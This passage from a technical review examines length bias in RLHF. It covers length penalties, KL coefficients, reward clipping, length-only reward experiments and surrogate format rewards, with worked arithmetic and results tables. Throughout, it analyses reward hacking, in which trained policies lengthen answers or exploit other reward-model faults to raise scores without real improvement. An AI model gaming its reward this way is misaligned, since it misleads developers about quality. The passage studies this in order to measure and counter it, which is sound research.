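To find out why long answers hurt accuracy, Nohara and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. As length increased, this answer was correct on more problems, even where average accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. But more of the individual samples differed from it.

Suppose a model that gives short answers has a most common answer that is right on 60% of problems, and 80% of its samples agree with that answer. If no other samples are correct, its accuracy is 48%. Under the same assumption, a model that gives longer answers, with a most common answer that is right on 65% of problems but only 70% agreement, scores 45.5%. The second model is less accurate on a single try but more accurate under a majority vote over many samples.

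Developers can recognise excessive shortening by sampling several answers to the same question and checking how often they agree and how often the most common one is correct. Under a moderate penalty, the answers agree more and the most common one stays almost as accurate. Under a strong penalty, the most common answer is wrong more often, and for most of the models agreement also falls. A developer who plans to take a majority vote should use a weaker penalty than one who will sample a single answer.

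A collapse may begin at a weaker penalty with a learned reward than with a correctness check. The check gives a short wrong answer no reward, but a reward model may score a short, mediocre answer only slightly below a good one. Saving a few dozen tokens can then make up for the difference.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

A developer often knows how long answers should be but not which α will produce that length. The program can search for α during training by comparing recent answers with a target length:

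α ← max(0, α + η · (mean length − target length))

The coefficient α rises while answers are longer than the target and falls while they are shorter, with η setting the size of each adjustment. This is a standard way to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit, and it finds the break-even coefficient without measuring b. In the invented example, a target of 200 tokens leads to α = 0.0012, and a target of 150 to α = 0.0014.

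The rule also lowers α as soon as answers fall below the target length, which helps prevent the progressive shortening that a fixed α can cause. It adjusts α in the same way when a new reward model has a different scale.

Choosing η is difficult. In the example, if the policy responded fully to each adjustment before the next one, η = 0.000002 would close half the remaining gap to the target each time, while η = 0.000008 would make answers alternate indefinitely between too long and too short by the same amount. Real policies respond over many updates, so α keeps rising while answers are still long and can end up far too high. Small adjustments, averaging over several batches and an upper limit on α all reduce this risk.

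A target length does not protect quality. If good answers need 250 tokens and the target is 150, the rule raises α until answers lose useful content. A coefficient that climbs well above the measured slope b may mean the target is too short. Like a single length limit, a single target for all prompts doesn't account for how long the answer to each question needs to be.

ALP addresses the difference between prompts by making the coefficient depend on how often the model succeeds:

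R′ = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − α·L·max(accuracy on the prompt, 1/G)

G is the number of answers sampled for the prompt. With eight answers, the per-token penalty is eight times as large on a prompt that the model always solves as on one that it solves once. The penalty also rises during training as accuracy improves, whereas SmartThinker, described earlier, lowers its penalty as accuracy improves. Both approaches still need tuning. In Nohara and colleagues' sweeps, ALP did best overall at one penalty strength and worse at higher or lower ones.

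A learned reward gives no solve rate, so the simplest option with PPO is to set a separate length target and α for each type of prompt.

### A tuning procedure

1. Train once without a length penalty, using the β, reward normalisation and number of updates planned for the final run. Compare the result with the starting model on answer length and length-controlled win rate. If answers barely grow, as in some runs with recent reward models, there may be nothing to fix.

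2. Measure the slope b within prompts, for both the starting model and the trained model. Plot reward against length as well. If the curve flattens, use the slope near the desired length. Where it is close to zero, charge only for overlong answers.

3. Try α at a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of b, and keep β fixed. Much larger steps can skip the useful range.

4. Record the learned reward, the penalised reward and answer length separately. If the learned reward stays flat, check the value network and the stability of training before blaming α, and repeat the run with half the coefficient. If answers become shorter than the starting model's, have a judge compare the two before training further.

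5. Compare runs of similar length, and give each method the same number of runs. Include human ratings for the final candidates if possible.

6. Test mathematics, programming and instruction-following separately, and look at each score as well as the average. Any large drop from the unpenalised run is a reason to lower α, or to leave prompts that need long working out of the penalty.

7. Keep the smallest α that brings answers to an acceptable length. If every setting that removes the padding also lowers quality, retrain the reward model to ignore length. In the tests by Chen, Li and Zhao and their colleagues, that worked better than the length penalty they compared it with.

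## Raising the KL coefficient instead

PPO-based RLHF usually already includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from its starting model. Because the starting model's answers are usually shorter, a developer can try raising the penalty's coefficient, β, instead of adding a length penalty to the reward. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a way to preserve the starting model's knowledge and to limit reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward, so any effect on length is a by-product.

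### The KL cost of a longer answer

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes the KL penalty as penalizing a model for making answers more probable when the starting model would rarely have given them. It does not penalize length itself, so a longer answer incurs little penalty if the starting model could easily have written it, and an unusually short one is penalized too.

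As *Cliff* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, notes, the length of a model's answers depends on the probability of the end-of-text token at each position. Suppose, as illustrative arithmetic, that this probability is the same at every position and that training changes nothing else. A 1% chance of stopping gives a mean length of 100 tokens, and a 0.5% chance gives 200. The divergence is the expected number of tokens times the divergence at each one:

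KL = 200 · [0.005 · ln(0.005 / 0.01) + 0.995 · ln(0.995 / 0.99)] ≈ 0.31 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The same calculation for other changes gives:

| Change in mean length | KL (nats) | Cost at β = 0.04 | Cost at β = 0.12 | Length penalty, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 50 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.023 | −0.05 |
| 100 to 110 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
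| 100 to 200 | 0.31 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| 100 to 400 | 1.63 | 0.065 | 0.195 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 1.00 |

Doubling the length adds the same 0.31 nats of KL divergence whether it adds 100 tokens or 1,000, because the divergence depends on the ratio of the new length to the old. The first few extra tokens add almost no penalty. Each further token adds more than the last, but in this example the penalty per token never rises much above β/100, or 0.0004 at β = 0.04. If the learned reward rises by 0.001 per token, that penalty is too small to stop answers from growing to the cap. At β = 0.12, they settle at about 580 tokens. A length coefficient of 0.001 would remove the incentive to grow at either value of β.

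The example probably understates the KL penalty for lengthening responses in real models. A constant chance of stopping makes lengths vary widely, with a standard deviation about equal to the mean. If the starting lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, raising the mean by 100 tokens would add 2 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.08 at β = 0.04 and 0.24 at β = 0.12.

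Changes in wording also increase the penalty on longer outputs. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on multilingual question answering, notes that a penalty summed over tokens grows with length and can favour shorter outputs. Suppose the policy's wording has drifted from the starting model's by an average of 0.05 nats per token. Each extra token then adds 0.05β to the KL penalty, or 0.002 at β = 0.04, which is twice the length penalty in the table. This per-token amount is zero when training starts and grows as the wording drifts, so the developer doesn't control it directly. The policy can also reduce it by returning to the starting model's wording, without shortening its outputs.

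### Two ways to reach the same length

The earlier formula for the ideal policy, in which mean length changes by about Var(L)·(b − α)/β, shows the main difference between the two coefficients. Raising β shrinks the change in length but can't reverse it. Raising α can. In the invented example with a starting mean of 200 tokens and a break-even coefficient of 0.0012, either coefficient can bring the mean down from 500 tokens to 300:

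| | Mean length | Rise in learned reward | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01, α = 0 | 500 | 1.00 | 50 nats |
| β = 0.03, α = 0 | 300 | 0.33 | 5.6 nats |
| β = 0.01, α = 0.0008 | 300 | 0.76 | 34 nats |

The length penalty keeps more than twice as much of the reward gain as tripling β, which cuts all gains to a third, including those unrelated to length. However, the penalised policy ends up much further from the starting model, where the reward model's scores are less reliable, so part of its extra reward may not be real. A higher β makes more sense when the reward model has many unknown faults than when its main fault is a preference for length.

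### PPO runs with β tripled

Singhal and colleagues raised β from 0.04 to 0.12 on all three of their datasets and found that larger values kept training from converging. The table also includes their runs with normalised rewards and their one successful run with a length penalty.

| | Mean tokens | Mean learned reward | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, standard PPO (β = 0.04) | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |
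| WebGPT, β = 0.12 | 120 | −0.06 | 45% |
| WebGPT, normalised rewards | 128 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Stack, standard PPO | 257 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Stack, β = 0.12 | 250 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Stack, normalised rewards | 249 | 0.40 | 46% |
| RLCD, standard PPO | 94 | 5.50 | 50% |
| RLCD, β = 0.12 | 97 | 5.20 | 43% |
| RLCD, normalised rewards | 82 | 5.00 | 41% |
| RLCD, length penalty | 72 | 5.20 | 44% |

On WebGPT, the higher β cut the growth in length from 130 tokens to 20 and kept just over half of the gain in learned reward. On Stack, answers stayed close to the 256-token cap, and almost two thirds of the reward gain disappeared. On RLCD, answers were slightly longer than under standard PPO and had a lower reward. The simulated annotators preferred standard PPO on all three datasets by more than chance would explain, though its WebGPT answers were nearly twice as long, which may have helped it.

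In the WebGPT result, the higher β probably worked mainly by limiting changes in wording or by slowing training as a whole, rather than by penalizing changes in the stopping probability. In the constant-chance example, going from 100 tokens to 230 adds about 0.47 nats of KL, which is a penalty of 0.056 at β = 0.12, while standard PPO gained 0.70 in reward. The penalty could be large enough to explain the result only if the starting model's lengths varied little.

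On RLCD, the length-penalty and high-KL runs both reached a learned reward of 5.20, and their win rates of 43% and 44% are indistinguishable with 500 prompts. But the penalised model averaged 72 tokens and the high-KL model 97, up from 59 before PPO. If the annotators favour length, the win rates understate how well the penalised model did against the high-KL one. This is one run of each kind on one dataset, and neither coefficient had a full sweep. Training also worked with the higher β on WebGPT and Stack, where it failed with the length penalty, so the higher β was more dependable even though it controlled length less well.

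Holding the policy closer to its starting point did not shift PPO toward improvements other than length. Singhal and colleagues compared answers within bands of 20 tokens to measure how much the reward rose at a given length. On WebGPT, the gain within bands was 0.03 with the higher β and 0.02 without it. On RLCD, the within-band share of the reward gain fell from 27% to 19% with the higher β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for direct preference optimization and related methods, where models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. This makes sense if longer answers raise the reward with relatively little KL divergence, as the arithmetic above suggests.

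### A sweep of β on Vicuna

The PPO experiments in *ODIN* used β values of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, although some runs at the smallest value did not finish. Larger values kept responses from growing too long, but they also pulled the policy back toward the starting model and lowered its win score. Without reward clipping, the best results came at smaller values of β.

The researchers also varied β to produce answers of different lengths with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces PPO's value network with the reward for the policy's most likely answer. Most of their first ReMax models averaged more than 225 tokens, so they added runs with β from 0.005 to 0.0095 in steps of 0.0005 to cover other lengths. A developer can adjust length with β, but each change to β also affects everything else the policy has learned.

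The largest β in this sweep is half the value Singhal and colleagues used for standard PPO, yet it still lowered the win score. The effect of a KL coefficient depends on the scale of the reward.

### Rescaling and clipping the reward

In their normalised runs, Singhal and colleagues subtracted a moving average of the batch mean from each reward and divided the result by σ, a moving average of the batch standard deviation. Dividing by σ acts like multiplying β by σ. With β = 0.04, a σ of 3 balances reward against the KL penalty as β = 0.12 would without normalisation, and a σ of 0.5 corresponds to β = 0.02, which lets the policy drift further.

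On WebGPT, the normalised run had almost the same length and reward as the run with β = 0.12. A σ of about 3 would explain this, but that is a wide spread for a reward model whose mean score rose by only 0.70 during standard PPO. The change of scale may also have altered how quickly PPO and its value network learned. The normalised run's answers were 102 tokens shorter than standard PPO's and its win rate was not significantly different, so normalising was one of the better restraints on this dataset. It did worse on RLCD, where it had the lowest reward and win rate of the three restrained runs.

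Clipping changes the balance between reward and KL penalty only for answers with extreme scores. It replaces any reward above c with c and any reward below −c with −c. With c = 2, for instance, raising an answer's score from 2 to 3 adds no reward, but any further drift from the reference policy still adds to the KL penalty.

*ODIN* compared PPO runs with rewards clipped at c = 2, clipped at c = 4 and not clipped. A well-chosen limit raised the win score at lengths close to the starting model's. In the ReMax runs, a limit of 1 was too tight for the policy to learn to write better answers. With clipping, changing β made little difference around the starting length, and runs with larger β improved. This is probably because the limit had already removed the high rewards that a larger β would have offset. The right limit depends on the reward model, since clipping at 2 does nothing if every score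 is between −2 and 2.

PPO has a separate clipping limit, ε, on how far one update can change an answer's probability. With unclipped rewards, lowering ε raised the frontier of win score against length by about 2.5 points. This pattern did not hold with clipped rewards, where ε values of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. The researchers found no simple rule for tuning these settings together.

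### A higher β as early stopping

An older study suggests that raising β may do little more than end training sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models, and PPO then trained a policy on one of the smaller models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the learned reward kept rising. A simple curve fitted the gold score:

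gold score = d · (a − k · ln d), with d = √KL

Here a and k are constants that depend on the reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score at a given KL distance stayed the same. A larger penalty only made the run level off at a shorter distance, much like stopping it early. It also raised the learned reward at each distance, which widened the gap between learned and gold scores. They warn that these results could be particularly sensitive to PPO's other settings.

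If the same holds for length, a developer does not need to train a separate model for every β. Frequent checkpoints from one run with a small β would give a similar choice between short answers with low reward and longer answers with higher reward. A length penalty can produce combinations of length and reward that none of those checkpoints would, such as the 72-token model on RLCD with the same reward as the 97-token one.

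Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL distance to compare different training methods. A policy can drift far in KL distance without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change, such as halving the chance of stopping, can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance.

### Faults other than length

A KL penalty restrains the policy broadly, which helps when the policy exploits several faults at once. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested PPO with a KL penalty and PPO with Singhal and colleagues' length penalty on four open models. Plain PPO got much worse late in training. The length penalty made training more stable, but win rates still declined late in training. The researchers attribute this decline to faults that length does not capture, such as excessive caution. The KL penalty largely prevented the decline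 but limited how much the model improved.

They compared the KL penalty and the length penalty separately with EPPO, but not with each other. EPPO is their own version of PPO, which penalises changes in the size of the signals passing through the network's final layer. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 chose EPPO's response minus the percentage on which it chose the other method's, so a smaller number is better for the KL or length penalty.

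| | General instructions, KL | General instructions, length | Summaries, KL | Summaries, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 42 | 39 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 29 | 38 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 26 | 28 | 24 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 30 | 37 | 36 | 30 |

The KL penalty came closer to EPPO than the length penalty did on general instructions, but the length penalty came closer on summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries have less room for faults like excessive caution, so controlling length may address more of the problem there. The comparison is indirect and GPT-4 may favour longer answers, but the pattern is consistent across all four models.

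A length penalty can also create a new problem. When Lamparth and colleagues added their per-token penalty to GRPO, answers became shorter, but the policy expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor factual accuracy changed, and the result held over four random seeds at each setting. These runs already included a KL penalty with β = 0.02, so a modest KL penalty was not enough to prevent the shift.

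### Dropping the KL penalty

Many recent training runs have no KL penalty at all. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as large models trained without it and Kimi K2 as one trained with it. DAPO also omits it. These examples mostly come from training with correctness checks, which give the policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward does.

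Ackermann and colleagues tested the difference on Qwen2.5 models with a variant of GRPO. Their alternative to the KL penalty, gradient regularisation, steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. Scores for the learned reward are win rates against reference answers, and the starting models scored 12.8%, 20.6% and 26.3%. The other scores are accuracy on school mathematics.

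| Reward | Model size | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Correctness and format check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Correctness and format check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
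| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy or made almost no difference when the reward was a correctness check, but it helped at every model size when the reward was learned. With a language model as judge and no restraint, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Success on mathematics without a KL penalty is therefore a poor reason to drop the penalty from RLHF. The win rates are not corrected for length, so they don't show how much of the KL penalty's benefit came from changes in answer length.

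*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the KL penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward itself. Raising the KL coefficient β therefore does not remove a reward model's bias toward longer responses.

Reference resets, a newer practice, weaken the restraint on length further. The developer periodically replaces the starting model in the KL term with the current policy. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 62.2% to 78.1%. But each reset makes the policy's current length the new baseline. In the constant-chance example, doubling the length in one step adds 0.31 nats of KL, while doubling it in ten equal proportional steps, with a reset after each, adds about 0.025 nats in total. A developer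 who resets the reference can't rely on the KL penalty to hold length down over a long run, and needs a separate length penalty if answers keep growing.

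## What runs rewarded for length alone show

How much a developer gives up by restraining length depends on how much of PPO's gain came from length in the first place. To find out, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with no reward model at all. The reward in these length-only runs was

R = 1 − |L/T − 1|

where T is a target length: 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT, a 100-token answer earns 1 − |100/156 − 1| = 0.64, a 156-token answer earns 1, and a 200-token answer earns 0.72. Content makes no difference, so 156 tokens of nonsense would earn the full reward. Below the target, each extra token adds 1/156, or 0.0064. That is close to the 0.005 per token by which the learned reward rose during standard PPO on WebGPT.

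### Results against the starting model

The researchers kept the KL coefficient at 0.04 and added two controls. The first was a length-only run with no KL penalty. For the second, they did no training and instead sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The win rates below are measured against the starting model, using the same simulated annotators and 500 prompts as before.

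| | WebGPT tokens | WebGPT win rate | Stack tokens | Stack win rate | RLCD tokens | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 50% | 203 | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 | 58% | 257 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| PPO, length only | 118 | 56% | 252 | 59% | 98 | 64% |
| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 248 | 58% | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 | 48% | 249 | 57% | 117 | 52% |

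On all three datasets, the length-only run's win rate was within two points of the win rate of the run with a learned reward. With 500 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about four points, so these differences are weak evidence that either run was better.

On WebGPT, PPO with the learned reward added 130 tokens to the average answer, bringing it to 230. PPO with a reward for length alone added 18, bringing it to 118, and achieved a similar win rate. These results complicate the usual interpretation that PPO's gain was simply length. If annotators had just been rewarding extra words, the 230-token answers should have won far more often.

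The longest-of-eight control also indicates that length-only PPO changed something besides length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the control's answers were longer than those of the length-only run, but they were not significantly better than the starting model's ordinary answers. The control may somewhat understate the benefit of length, though, because the longest of eight samples is sometimes the one in which the model rambled. On Stack, every method ended near 250 tokens with a win rate of 57% to 59%, so extra length may be enough to beat the starting model there.

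Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the improvement. A policy rewarded only for length could reach the target by repeating itself, but the starting model would rarely write that way, so the KL penalty would be high. Adding description would incur a smaller penalty.

The evidence for this is thin. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference on Stack. On RLCD, the run without it averaged 163 tokens against a target of 120. Even if every answer had that length, the reward would be only 0.64, compared with 0.82 at 98 tokens, so the run may have trained badly. Staying close to the starting model is not enough to improve answers. Picking the longest of eight samples adds at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, of KL divergence by a standard formula, and it did not help on WebGPT or RLCD. Counting repeated phrases in the answers from both kinds of run would test the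 idea more directly.

### Length-only runs against standard PPO

The table above compares each trained model only with the starting model. The first version of the paper also compares the length-only runs with standard PPO, but the later version leaves this out. Singhal and colleagues report in the first version that the length-only runs won on 48% of prompts for WebGPT, 43% for Stack and 48% for RLCD. Length-only runs without the KL penalty won on 47%, 42% and 44%, in the same order.

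These figures show why it is risky to subtract win rates against a shared opponent. The Bradley-Terry model, which underlies the reward models, turns each win rate into a gap between two scores, and gaps add up. If the annotators followed it, the earlier table would be enough to predict the direct results:

| Length-only run against standard PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from win rates against the starting model | 48% | 51% | 51% |
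| Measured | 48% | 43% | 48% |

The prediction is off by eight points on Stack, more than chance would explain. Both trained models beat the starting model equally often, but the one trained on the learned reward was clearly better when the two were compared directly. Their answers were almost the same length (257 and 252 tokens), so the policy had learned something other than length from the reward model. Comparisons with the starting model may have hidden this because its answers were about 50 tokens shorter, and the annotators may have judged many of those comparisons by length.

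The annotators could not reliably tell the two models apart on RLCD, where lengths were also close, or on WebGPT. But on WebGPT the length-only answers were half as long as the other model's, so any bias toward length would have counted against them.

The first version of the paper gives the Stack target as 200 tokens and the second gives it as 250, although both report the same lengths and win rates. The target of 250 fits the mean of 252 better.

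### Reward gained at equal length

The comparison within 20-token bands, mentioned earlier for the higher KL coefficient, also measures the role of length inside ordinary PPO runs. Singhal and colleagues averaged the change in reward across the bands:

gain at equal length = Σ n_k · (mean reward after PPO − mean reward before) / Σ n_k

where n_k is the number of answers in band k from both models together. They call the result non-length reward gain (NRG). Dividing it by the total rise in reward gives the share that does not come from moving answers into longer bands.

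In an invented example, 80 of 100 answers before PPO are short and score 0, and the other 20 are long and score 1. After PPO, 20 are short and score 0.1, and 80 are long and score 1.1. The mean reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but it rises by only 0.1 within each length group, so one seventh of the gain remains when length is held constant.

The first version of the paper has the complete figures for the three datasets:

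| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise in learned reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The totals do not match the mean rewards the paper reports elsewhere, which imply rises of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10. With those rises, the shares would be about 3%, 70% and 23%. The order of the datasets would stay the same, but the Stack figure is uncertain.

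The 2% on WebGPT is also less reliable than it seems. The starting model's answers average 100 tokens and the trained model's 230, so few fall into the same length bands. The estimate therefore rests on the starting model's unusually long answers and the trained model's unusually short ones. For this reason, the researchers repeated the calculation with the higher KL coefficient, which kept lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, which is still small.

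The method has two other biases that are hard to correct for. Answers in the same length band may respond to different prompts, and some prompts attract higher scores than others. The method also counts useful detail as length. If PPO teaches a model to add a correct 60-word explanation, the answer moves up several bands, and the equal-length figure leaves out most of the reward for the explanation.

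Part of Stack's high share probably comes from the token cap, which left PPO little room to raise the reward through longer outputs, rather than from a better reward model.

### How far the result extends

Even when a reward model is much more accurate than a simple preference for length, PPO may learn little from it beyond producing longer answers. On RLCD, the reward model was right on 80% of pairs, compared with 63% for always choosing the longer answer, yet PPO rewarded only for length was still competitive with standard PPO. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward models with 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models improved accuracy only slightly.

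Changing the preference data had a larger effect on Stack. When the researchers trained a reward model on pairs balanced for length, PPO shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 257-token answers on 57% of prompts, compared with 43% for the length-only run. The same policy and algorithm could therefore produce better answers at little more than half the length. The balanced reward model did not help in this way on RLCD, where the PPO model won only 44%, so the Stack result shows that balancing can help but not that it does so reliably.

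The annotators' bias is harder to remove from the length-only results. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares models' answers with opponents' answers of matched length. In its tests of TÜLU 2, a family of open chat models, direct preference optimization still improved the win rate at matched length, but the improvement looked larger when lengths differed. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, the direct comparisons on RLCD and Stack are the most trustworthy because the lengths were nearly equal.

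Training may also help a little regardless of the reward, for example by making the model's output less random. Singhal and colleagues did not include a run with random rewards, but *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) included one for instruction-following, using GRPO. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks judged by language models. BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer and penalises answers that are too short.

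| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 |
| Random | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 |
| Learned reward | 45.9 | 36.2 |

Random rewards barely helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one. This makes it less likely that the length-only runs improved merely because PPO was running, although the random-reward runs used a different algorithm and different models.

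BLEU did nearly as well as the learned reward on the 7B model. Since BLEU draws on the content of the reference answers, a crude reward can rival a reward model for reasons that have little to do with length. In a separate test on 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, Chang and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer matched the voters' choices 65% of the time, compared with 77% and 78% for two recent reward models. Recent reward models thus contain a good deal of information beyond length, but the RLCD result suggests that PPO may not use it.

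### Format and length as stand-ins for correct answers

Mathematics allows a cleaner check on quality, because a program can mark the final answer. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models with GRPO on problems whose answers they withheld. A solution earned 1 point for putting a valid mathematical expression in the answer box, right or wrong, plus a length reward:

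- 1 − (1 − x/p)², if x is at most p
- 1 − 2·((x − p)/(1 − p))², if x is above p

Here x is the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, and p is usually 0.5. The length reward is 0.75 for an answer at a quarter of the maximum, 1 at half, 0.5 at three quarters, and −1 at the maximum. An answer with the wrong format cannot receive a positive reward, whatever its length.

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

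| Starting model | Before | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

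Xin and colleagues report that models rewarded for format and length reach 92% to 107% of the scores they reach when trained with correct answers. Those percentages include the accuracy the models had before training. If only the improvement from training is counted, rewarding format and length produced 78% of the gain from correct answers for the largest Qwen model and 85% for Llama. Three of the models gained more than they did with correct answers.

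Most of this gain came from format. The length reward added 0.1 to 5.3 points. The smaller differences may be noise, because one of the three benchmarks has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer on it raises the average by more than a point. No run was rewarded for length alone, so the experiment is not a math version of the one by Singhal and colleagues.

The shape of the length reward mattered more than its details. Replacing the curves with two straight lines lowered the 7B model's average score from 56.8 to 51.0, still far above the starting score. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 changed little, but with p = 0.1, answers kept shrinking and accuracy fell after an early rise. Xin and colleagues also tried a published reward that keeps rising with length, adding L divided by the maximum length to a correctness check, and answers quickly grew toward the length limit. By step 54, 53% of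 them were cut off and accuracy had dropped sharply, even though the reward also favored correct answers.

Training seems mainly to have helped the models use abilities they already had. On MATH500, the 7B model could solve 94% of problems within 64 attempts, both before training and after training with each reward. Its chance of being right on a single attempt improved.

The choice of starting model therefore matters, and Qwen's mathematics models are unusual. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes runs in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8%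 for Llama-3.1-8B. Other explanations are GRPO's clipping and the strength of the starting model, and the question remains open. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it.

Xin and colleagues partly address this concern. Their method still worked with clipping turned off (55.0 on average), and it also helped Llama and Mathstral. On three benchmarks less likely to be in Qwen's training data, the 7B model rose from 5.2 to 18.8, compared with 16.3 after training with correct answers. But they did not test random rewards in the same set-up, so the gains on Qwen are still hard to attribute to format and length specifically.

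### Newer runs with learned rewards

In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), DatologyAI treats the 2023 result as a general fact about RLHF, describing length as "most of what RLHF does in the helpfulness setting". This goes further than the evidence, which comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and three datasets, with a clear exception on Stack. DatologyAI also notes that nobody has run a clean equivalent of the experiment for models that read images.

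Later experiments contradict it as a general rule. In the GR³ chat tests described earlier, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a large gain for an 8-billion-parameter model with almost no change in answer length. Weng and colleagues found something stronger on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters:

| GLM-4.7-Flash | Average score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
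| Before training | 42.95 | 6,571 |
| No length control | 60.30 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 54.80 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 60.03 | 4,904 |

With QGLAS, the paper's own method, the model kept 98% of its gain while its outputs became a quarter shorter than before training, so extra length can't have been the source of that gain. The other two methods kept about 70% at a similar length, so how much of the gain is lost depends heavily on how training pushes the model toward shorter outputs.

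Ruling out length does not establish that the answers improved. The average combines IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, with two benchmarks judged by GPT-4.1. Without length control, the judged scores rose from 28 to 60 on difficult prompts and from 48 to 81 on creative writing, while the IFBench score fell from 53 to 40. The policy may have learned to produce other features that both the reward model and GPT-4.1 score highly.

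*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes the closest recent equivalent of a length-only reward on chat. Its reward came from a classifier that learned to tell expert answers from the model's using only an answer's length and its mix of five topics. The classifier's scores correlated with length at 0.92 to 0.98. When the classifier was kept fixed during training, answers grew longer and moved away from the experts' lengths, and the reward ended up ranking the policy above the experts. When the classifier was updated throughout training, lengths stayed much closer to the experts'. Singhal and colleagues' reward fell once answers passed a target length, but the fixed classifier had no such target. These measurements give little evidence about whether the answers got better.

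### What a penalty has left to work with

Where most of the rise in learned reward comes from longer answers, a penalty strong enough to hold answers at their starting length should remove most of that rise. As a rough estimate from the equal-length figures, 2% of standard PPO's gain would remain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

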